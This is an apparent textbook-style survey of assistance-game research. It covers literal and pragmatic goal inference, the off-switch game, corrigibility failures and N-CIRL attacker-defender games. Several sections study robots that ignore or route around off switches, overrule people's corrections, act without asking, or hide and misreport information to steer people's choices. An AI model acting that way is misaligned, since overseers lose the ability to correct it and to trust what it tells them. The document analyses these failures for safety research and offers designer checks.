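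Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant whose objective was the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward.

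## Deciding whether the person is teaching or just working

AssistanceZero assumes that the person is just building, whereas in CIRL's optimal pair the person chooses some actions to inform the robot. An engineer has to choose which assumption to build into the robot. A *literal* learner treats every action as work on the task, while a *pragmatic* learner treats actions as chosen to inform it.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, and a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. People are allowed to walk on the pavement, and the robot has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes either route with equal probability, but a teacher always crosses the grass to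 show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees someone keep to the pavement. The literal robot lowers that probability to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and the pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. Zero is too low if the person was just walking, and 1/3 is too high if they were teaching.

Both robots belong to a chain of models, each of which refers to the one before:

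1. A working human chooses the best action for the task and ignores the robot.
2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching a working human.
3. A teaching human chooses actions by considering how a literal robot will respond.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching a teaching human.

The chain could continue, with a human who anticipates the pragmatic robot and so on, but most of the research stops here.

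### A limit on what a literal robot can infer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the example of a human and a robot that have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each incorrect block.

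Let b be the robot's prior belief that the human wants the wide shape. A working human who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, and so places it at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = 1/2 this is 2/3, the same as for the observer who took the courier for an expert. At b = 0.3 it is 0.6 / 1.3 ≈ 0.46. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its own block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the goal is the tall shape and adds the side block. A human who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it with either first move.

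A more rational human would not help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one. Noise weakens the evidence, because a human who wants the wide shape would then sometimes place a block on top by mistake. In general, if an action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m for a rival goal, the literal robot's belief cannot rise above mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). In this example, k = 1 and m = 2. When both goals have the same best actions, the robot learns nothing.

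### How a pragmatic reading removes the limit

The teaching human compares the two placements by predicting the literal robot's response. In the paper's calculation, this imagined robot is itself Boltzmann-rational. With b = 0.3 and β = 1 for the robot, it follows a side block with another side block 46% of the time, and follows a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The human's expected scores are then:

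| Human wants | Places block at side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

The human's best action is now to place a block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. When a pragmatic robot that expects this human sees a side block, it becomes certain that the shape is wide and completes it. The human loses nothing by signalling, because a side block was correct anyway.

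This argument depends on the imagined robot's noise. At b = 0.3, a literal robot that never erred would always complete the tall shape, so both placements would earn the same reward and the human would have no reason to prefer either.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this procedure is optimal for games they call *action-separable*. In such a game, the teaching human's best actions for each goal are not best for any other goal, and the pair can still earn as much reward after signalling as if the robot had known the goal from the start. One round of best responses, in which the human responds to the literal robot and the pragmatic robot responds to that human, then gives an optimal pair of strategies. This is because the human's first action reveals the goal without reducing the reward the pair can earn, and no pair can do better than one whose robot knew the goal all along.

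The algorithm checks both conditions and finds the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. But only a narrow class of games meets the conditions. The office-supply game does not, because three human actions cannot identify every θ from 0 to 1 and a human with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to signal. When one action is best for several goals, the robot can only partly identify the goal, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such games to future work.

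They also calculated the robot's belief for a range of priors and levels of noise. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the limit, while the pragmatic robot's approached 1 as the human became more rational. For b = 0.3, their formulas give these beliefs in the wide shape after a side block:

| Human's β | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
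| 5 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.46 | 1 |

The pragmatic robot does much worse when its prior belief in the wide shape is very low. At b = 0.01, a human who wants the tall shape loses only 0.017 points by starting at the side, so even a fairly careful human would start there almost half the time. The human's β would have to be about 270 before a side block raised the robot's belief in the wide shape above 1/2. The paper's claim that the human can correct the pragmatic robot from any starting belief therefore holds only in the limit of perfect rationality.

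### An earlier test with recipes

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already combined a teaching human with a pragmatic robot. They looked for a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent, instead of stopping after four models. In their example, a human wants soup but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. The human signals soup by waiting for a turn instead of chopping spinach, much as in the cooking game of Malik and colleagues. A pragmatic robot understands the signal, but a literal robot fails to infer the right recipe from the same actions.

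With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one in the following share of games:

| Human's β | Literal robot, working human | Pragmatic robot, teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but each robot was paired only with the kind of human it expected, so the table doesn't show what happens when the robot is wrong about the human.

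Fisac and colleagues also point out that there may be more than one fixed point. In the office-supply game, for example, the reversed code is also a fixed point. The chain of models avoids this ambiguity in the block game by starting from a human who ignores the robot, because that person's ordinary behaviour makes one code the natural choice.

### When the robot expects the wrong kind of person

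Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse: reading a teacher literally or reading a worker pragmatically. They proved that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the four pairings have a fixed order:

pragmatic robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with worker ≥ pragmatic robot with worker

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is defined as the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a worker does. The third holds because the literal robot is defined as the best response to a worker. The proof still works if the teacher is imperfect, as long as the teacher does at least as well as a worker with the literal robot.

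The block game illustrates the ranking. Suppose that 30% of people want the wide shape, the robot's prior is also 0.3, and people choose without noise.

| Pairing | Share who get the shape they want |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, teaching human | 100% |
| Literal robot, teaching human | 70% |
| Literal robot, working human | 70% |
| Pragmatic robot, working human | 65% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right for 70% of people. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who wants the wide one, but the wrong shape for half of the workers who want the tall one, because that half happens to start at the side.

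The ranking alone does not establish Milli and Dragan's conclusion that a literal robot may be the safer choice. The two mistakes, using a literal robot with a teacher and using a pragmatic robot with a worker, involve different people, and an engineer can choose only the robot. In the block game, choosing the pragmatic robot gains 30 percentage points with teachers and loses 5 with workers, so the better choice depends on what share of people teach.

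### What people did

Milli and Dragan tested the theory on recordings from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people steered across grids to a goal worth 10 points. The grids had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. The experimenters told all the participants which colours were safe. They asked half of them to just do the task, and told the other half that another person would watch and then use what they learned on a new grid. The second person's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

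The participants who were teaching visited more kinds of safe tile and sometimes looped back and forth between them. On average, they returned 1.38 times to a tile they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for those who were just working. Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumes ordinary work, so a literal learner can benefit from teaching.

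Milli and Dragan gave the recordings to a literal and a pragmatic robot and counted how often each picked the right reward function. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with workers than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with teachers, although this difference was not statistically significant. When simulated teachers followed the pragmatic robot's model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, so the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from the model.

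People don't always teach when asked to. The teaching model fit better than the working model for only 70.0% of those who were meant to be teaching, while the working model fit better for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task. In a simulation where only 70% of the teachers taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person mixes teaching and working. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when every simulated person used an even mixture, and 90% accurate when the mixture varied between people as it did in the data.

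This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model did not improve its guesses, even though that model predicted people's actions much better.

A model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. In a small example from the paper, people with goal A take action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Compare two models:

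| Model | Goal A: actions 1, 2, 3 | Goal B: actions 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Second | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

The observed actions are four times as probable under the first model as under the second. But only action 2 leaves any doubt about the goal, and after that action A and B are equally likely under the first model, while the second correctly makes B twice as likely as A. If both goals have equal priors, the probability of the full set of true goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125 under the first model and (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148 under the second.

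Two other experiments are more favourable to pragmatic learners. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) told human observers whether a demonstration was meant to communicate. The observers learned better when the demonstrator was really teaching, and also when they interpreted the behaviour as teaching. This suggests that the weak point in Milli and Dragan's test was the robot's model of teachers, not pragmatic reading in general.

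The other experiment, in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), uses "pragmatic" for a learner that has no model of the teacher but earns an extra reward during training when it can recognise its own goals from its own movements. Simulated robot arms learned to stack blocks from 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals. With a teacher who made no effort to be clear, the pragmatic learner inferred 61% of the goals and a literal one 31%. This seems to contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, but doesn't bear on it because the learner doesn't model the teacher.

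### Accuracy against control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. Lazarski's undergraduate thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), calls such a robot "corrigible by design". In the block game, the perfectly confident pragmatic robot always places its block at the side, so the human's block decides the shape. The literal robot with a prior of 0.3 builds the tall shape whatever the human does. A person who noticed how each robot behaves could therefore get either shape with the pragmatic robot, but only the tall shape with the literal one.

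This is a real advantage, but a person who hasn't noticed may use that control by accident. Whether the pragmatic robot does better overall depends on the share t of people who teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, suggest that an observer could be uncertain whether an action is meant to communicate. In the block game, a robot that knew t would respond to a side block with the belief

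b / (b + ½(1 − b)(1 − t))

With t = 0 this is the literal robot's 2b / (1 + b), and with t = 1 it is the pragmatic robot's 1. It is above 1/2 when t is greater than (1 − 3b) / (1 − b), which is also the point at which the pragmatic robot starts to satisfy more people than the literal one. At b = 0.3, only one person in seven has to teach. At b = 0.2 it is half, and at b = 0.01 it is 98%. If 70% of people taught, as in the grid experiment, the pragmatic robot would be the better choice for priors above about 0.13. (Above 1/3 the two robots act identically.)

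A robot might also look for signs of teaching in the human's behaviour. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people tend to see a movement as communicative if it is repetitive and unlikely to serve any outside purpose. The loops in the grid experiment fit this description, but a single block at the side does not, because it looks the same whether the human is teaching or working.

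All of these thresholds assume that the robot's prior is correct. Suppose its prior probability that a person wants the wide shape is 0.3, but half of people want it. The literal robot still always builds the tall shape and satisfies 50% of people. The pragmatic robot satisfies 75% even if nobody teaches, because it satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape and half of the others. The argument from control is therefore strongest when the robot starts with a mistaken belief about what people want.

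Neither paper tests this case with people. Milli and Dragan's robots started by assigning equal probability to all eight rewards, and their participants recorded demonstrations without seeing a robot respond, so they could not adjust. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated only the probabilities each robot would assign after one action by the kind of human it assumes. In a decisive experiment, people would work with both robots over several rounds, with only some of them told to teach, and the robots would start with correct priors in some games and wrong ones in others. The argument from control would gain support if the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one at first but better once people had seen how it responds, especially when it started with a wrong prior. If the literal robot still did as well or better after practice, even with people who were trying to teach, Milli and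 Dragan's advice would hold for live assistance as well as for recorded demonstrations.

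## Checking whether the assistant accepts correction

In the block game, a literal robot with the wrong prior builds the wrong shape no matter where the person puts the first block, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this a form of incorrigibility. That failure may last only until the person's next turn. A robot that understands an order to stop and carries on anyway is a more serious problem. Assistance games seem to protect against this, because a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to listen.

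### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
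- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The robot tries to maximise the person's payoff, so this is a small CIRL game. A person who judges perfectly allows the action only if U is positive, which makes waiting worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

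This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out an old box. Throwing it out is worth +6 if the box is junk and −8 if the person wants to keep it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the box being junk.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6.

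Deferring gains 3.2, but only because the robot expects the person's choice to depend on what is in the box. If it modelled the switch as a random event that lets the action go ahead with probability q, regardless of what is in the box, waiting would be worth 0.4q, which is at most 0.4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about shutdown requests in general, arguing that a request is a credible signal and that an agent that cares about people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to ignoring it.

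### When the person makes mistakes

Now let the person choose wrongly with probability ε, whether or not the box is junk. Waiting is then worth

3.6(1 − ε) − 3.2ε = 3.6 − 6.8ε

This is more than 0.4 when ε is below 3.2 / 6.8 ≈ 0.47. The person needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the robot is very unsure whether to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

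Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to allow better actions. The second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. A robot will not defer if it is fairly sure of the right action and its model treats the person's judgement as unreliable. Sometimes it should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

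*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal and Boltzmann assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the person's errors. The choice in the box example also depends on five numbers: the probability of junk, the two payoffs and the person's error rate in each case.

### When the robot becomes confident

The robot gains less from deferring as it learns. The table repeats the calculation for a robot that is increasingly sure the box is junk.

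| Probability of junk | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Gain | Waiting pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 5.86 | 5.94 | 0.08 | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 5.986 | 5.994 | 0.008 | 0.13% |

Neth (2025) gives an example in which a robot considers booking a hotel whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. On these numbers, a robot that mishears the answer more than about 1.2% of the time does better on average by booking without asking. Neth also questions whether a robot would always value the answer. The underlying theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case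 may prefer not to ask, since the answer could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also intractable in general, so a robot has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly (*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*).

A confident robot may overrule a person who has changed their mind. Suppose a person who errs 10% of the time says that the box is junk, which raises the robot's probability that it is junk from 0.6 to 0.93. The person then looks again and says to stop. If the robot treats the two answers as independent and equally reliable, they cancel out and the probability returns to 0.6. Throwing out the box is again worth 0.4, so the robot does it. But people often change their minds because they have noticed something, which makes the second answer more reliable, and the robot's model doesn't account for this.

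The usual reply is that a robot that has learned the right reward no longer needs correcting, because it loses nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and prevents mistakes by disobeying an imperfect one. This is a good reply if the robot's confidence is justified. If its model is wrong, more data can make it just as confident in the wrong reward, and uncertainty about the reward protects people only from errors to which the robot still assigns some probability.

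Designers can't solve this just by making the robot more uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to defer, but it earned less reward because it was worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### More rounds and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, and asking the person carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes both assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot proposes a harmful action and the person tells it to shut off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it might have a good one to propose next, so it does better by staying on and doing nothing for a round. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third reply, "wait", to ask for a different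 action. An order to shut off then means that no available action is worth taking.

Questions also take up people's time. If each one reduces the payoff by 0.1, the robot in the table stops asking before the probability it assigns to junk reaches 0.99. An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out an action the person has just rejected.

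Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of their model, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn about U from those sources and then decide for itself.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is the average reward it earns beyond what it would have earned by obeying. If the robot has the right model and acts on its average estimate of the reward, this advantage is never negative. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions and ten reward features, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the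 optimal orders. People who gave noisier orders benefited more from its disobedience in the end, but the robot took longer to learn from them.

The results are different when the robot's model lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose a heating robot assumes that a person's reward is a weight times the temperature. The hottest setting is best if the weight is positive, and the coldest is best if it is negative. No weight makes a middle setting the single best choice, so the robot overrides every order for a middle setting. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes earned less reward than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Including a feature is therefore the safer choice when a designer is unsure whether it matters.

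The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the reward. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks the reward that makes the orders most probable. Unlike the theoretically optimal Bayesian robot, it follows a person's first order whenever some reward in its model could justify that order, and acts the same even if its value of β is wrong.

Milli and colleagues use the first property to test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each, whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now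 designers should err on the side of obedience.

### Robots with a faulty reward model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people most need an off switch when the robot's own software is wrong, a case the theorems leave out. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders and whatever it has learned about θ. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The other games contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative however the person plays.

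Carey then tries several repairs:

| Change to the robot | What happens |
|---|---|
| It may choose whether to obey an off switch | The faulty robot ignores the switch, and the average stays negative |
| Engineers hard-wire it to stop on command | Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9 |
| It is hard-wired, but can avoid the place where the switch works | The faulty robot goes around it, and the average is negative again |
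| It gets a large reward for shutting down | Working robots shut down too, and the average is 0 |
| It gets the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on | The result depends on whether avoiding the switch brings a tiny cost or a tiny benefit |

The earlier theorems do not apply here because they assume the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems as the sign error, and CIRL assumes both players know the correct prior.

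The test that Milli and colleagues propose would miss some faults. Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the robot records that it predicted the order perfectly, so it passes the test and continues to perform the bad action indefinitely.

The example shows that uncertainty about θ does not help when the error lies elsewhere in the model. It does not show how common such errors are, since Carey chose the 10% figure for illustration. They can be more serious than the mild failures that Freedman and Gleave describe, because Carey's faulty robot goes straight to the outcome worth −50. Carey recommends giving the robot a small, separately verified module that can stop it even if the rest of its software is wrong, and ensuring that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid the module.

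Nayebi takes up part of this proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent has separate objectives for deferring to people and for keeping the switch usable, and both outrank its task reward, so a sign error in the task reward could not outweigh an order to stop. An error in the deference objective could still defeat the design, so engineers would have to verify that objective with particular care.

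### When the two sides see different things

So far the person has known everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which operating system the computer has. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays both players the following:

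| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would yield −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because it would yield 2. The overall average is then 1.

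The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the payoffs are shared.

If the assistant could report the type of code, it could ask every time and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring can be optimal if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can report all of it. Partial measures can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking when the person knows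 the full number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control. Allowing the assistant one extra message can also make it defer less.

Garber and colleagues argue that even a policy that gives the person the highest payoff can be worrying, because a payoff function may not capture everything the person wants. A designer who suspects this may reasonably accept a lower payoff in return for more deference.

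People also need accurate information to correct an assistant. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* identifies three reasons why an assistant with the same goals as a person might still withhold information:

- **It knows something it cannot say.** A person is choosing a software version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. It hides the incompatible ones. This reason disappears if the assistant can simply tell the person.
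- **It wants to learn a preference.** The assistant misreports the hardware of two computers, so that the person's choice between them reveals which type the person prefers. This reason disappears if the person can state the preference.
- **It expects mistakes.** The assistant shows a short summary instead of a full manual because the person may choose better with less detail.

In a small example of the third case, one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The summary identifies the better option but not its value, so the person compares 0 with an average of 4. The manual gives the exact value. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 earns about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they choose carelessly when they know that only 1 point is at stake. The summary's advantage is small and depends on taking the Boltzmann model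 literally.

When the assistant hides the incompatible versions, a person who knows its policy may be no worse informed, because they can infer that every version still on the list is compatible. Without knowing the policy, they only lose part of the list.

In a simulation with five products, the person and the assistant each knew different things about the products' value, and the assistant could hide some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself. With a more rational person, hiding products did more harm because it kept the person from using what they knew. An assistant with no private information never gained by hiding anything.

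### What a designer can check

A designer can first check whether the robot's prior covers the true reward by having the robot obey for a trial period and counting the orders that no reward in its model explains. Because of faults like the one Carey describes, the person should also judge what the robot did, not only whether it predicted the order. The designer can also reproduce Carey's experiment by reversing a sign in a test copy's reward model and seeing whether the stop command still works, including when the robot has a way to avoid the command.

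To measure how reliable a person's corrections are, the designer can have the robot propose actions whose value is already known. The two kinds of error should be counted separately. If the person stops a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂, deferring pays in the box example when

3.6e₁ + 3.2e₂ < 3.2

A person who never stops a good action but misses half of the bad ones easily meets this condition, while a person who stops everything does not, and a robot with an accurate model of that person would ignore them. The designer should then compare the measured rates with those in the robot's model, because a robot that overestimates the person's error rates will disregard corrections it should accept.

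The last check is whether the evidence justifies how fast the robot's uncertainty shrinks. The designer can record the robot's confidence in each proposal alongside the person's verdict. Among proposals that the robot is 99% sure are good, a reliable person should reject about one in a hundred. If the person rejects ten in a hundred, the robot is overconfident. Once the gain from deferring is too small to justify a question, the robot will stop asking and produce no new verdicts, so the designer has to keep sampling its actions for review.

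## Inferring the goal of an opponent or a strategic demonstrator

In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a payoff, so the person never gains by misleading the robot. An opponent may gain by misleading it, and so may one of several people who want different things from the same robot.

Ordinary IRL can still work on an opponent who does not react to being watched. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 36 simulated battles in which one side followed a script to assault, flank or fall back. The inferred rewards differed enough to identify the strategies. But the scripted side could not disguise its plan, for example by assaulting for a while before flanking.

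### A thief with two possible tastes

Non-cooperative IRL (N-CIRL), the zero-sum counterpart of CIRL, is for opponents who can disguise their plans. The attacker knows the reward parameter θ, called the intent, and receives the reward R. The defender knows only their shared prior over θ and receives −R. The players act simultaneously, then both see the actions and the new state, but neither sees the rewards during play.

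Zhang and colleagues, who introduced N-CIRL, give the example of a thief and a guard who each choose between a museum and a gallery every night. The museum is worth θ to the thief and the gallery 1 − θ, but at a guarded site the theft succeeds only half the time. Suppose that θ is equally likely to be 2/3 or 1/3, and that the game lasts two nights. A thief with θ = 2/3 prefers the museum and expects to earn the following each night:

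| Thief goes to | Guard at museum | Guard at gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gallery | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The payoffs are reversed for a thief who prefers the gallery. On the second night, the thief no longer has a reason to hide which site is the favourite, and goes there. On the first night, the guard knows nothing about the thief's preference and tosses a coin to choose which site to guard, so the favourite site is worth 1/2 to the thief on average and the other site 1/4.

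In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the thief goes to the museum on the first night, and the guard concludes that the thief prefers the museum and guards it on the second. The thief earns 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. But these strategies are not an equilibrium, because against this guard the thief could earn 1/4 + 2/3 = 11/12 by visiting the gallery first and then the unguarded museum.

### Pursuing the goal against hiding it

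To find the equilibrium, let x be the probability that the thief goes to the favourite site on the first night, where x is at least 1/2. The first night is then worth 1/4 + x/4. A guard who knows x and has seen the thief at one site will believe with probability x that this is the favourite, and will guard it. The second night is therefore worth x/3 + (1 − x) × 2/3 = 2/3 − x/3. With a discount factor γ, the total is

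1/4 + x/4 + γ(2/3 − x/3)

Raising x gains the thief a quarter of the increase on the first night and loses γ/3 of it on the second. If γ is below 3/4, the thief should go straight to the favourite site. If γ is above 3/4, the thief should toss a coin (x = 1/2), which reveals nothing. At γ = 1, the thief earns 7/8 by tossing a coin, slightly more than the 5/6 from going openly.

Longer games involve the same trade-off at every stage. Let b be the defender's belief about θ. The value of the game to the attacker satisfies

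v(s, b) = max min { g + γE[v(s′, b′)] }

The maximum is over the attacker's strategies for the current stage and the minimum is over the defender's. The first term, g, is the expected immediate reward, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the attacker's action. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this formula converges to the true value from any initial guess, and the solution also gives the attacker's strategy. A single belief is enough because, as in CIRL, only one player has private information.

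CIRL's recursion does not take a minimum because one imaginary coordinator can instruct both players, and neither has a reason to disobey. In N-CIRL, a coordinator could not enforce its plan. For example, if it told the thief to visit the museum first and the guard to follow, the thief would earn more by ignoring the instruction.

### Acting without a posterior

The defender cannot use this recursion, because calculating b′ requires the attacker's strategy, as in the courier example. Here the missing number is x.

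If the guard solves the game and assumes the equilibrium value, x = 1/2, its belief stays at 1/2 after the first night, and the two sites look equally worth guarding. The guard's choice still matters, because the thief will exploit a predictable choice. The table shows what the thief earns over two nights, with γ = 1, for different probabilities that the guard goes to the site where the thief was last seen.

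| Guard's probability | Thief goes openly | Thief visits the other site first |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 11/12 |

Only a probability of 7/8 leaves the thief with nothing to gain from either plan. The guard can find this probability by solving a second game, the *dual game*, in which the thief chooses the intent θ and receives an extra reward ζ(θ) added to the usual rewards. The guard keeps track of these extra rewards, one for each intent, instead of a belief.

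With the sign reversed, each payment is a limit on how much an attacker with that intent may still earn. In the example, both limits start at 7/8. A thief who goes to the museum on the first night earns an average of 1/2 if they prefer the museum and 1/4 if they prefer the gallery, which lowers the limits to 3/8 and 5/8. Guarding the museum with probability 7/8 on the second night keeps both kinds of thief within their limits. This calculation uses the thief's action but doesn't require knowing the thief's strategy. Zhang and colleagues rely on a 1998 theorem by Dinah Rosenberg that the defender's equilibrium strategy in the dual game is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game.

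Beliefs and budgets can take infinitely many values, so larger games need an approximation. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm stores the value of the game at a limited set of points, interpolates between them, and improves each stored value by solving a linear programme.

### Defending a computer network

They tested the algorithm on simulated computer networks. Each network is a graph whose nodes are conditions an attacker wants to bring about, such as control of a machine. The edges are exploits that lead from one condition to another. An exploit works 80% of the time unless the defender blocks it. The researchers generated 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes, with ten possible intents, and let each game run for as many stages as the graph had nodes.

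The rival defender used multi-agent IRL to infer an intent from old attack records, then played the equilibrium strategy for that intent, although the current attacker generally had a different one. Attackers earned less on average against the N-CIRL defender than against the rival. The test favored the rival in one respect, because the attacker played as if the defender knew its true intent and so did not exploit the rival's wrong inference.

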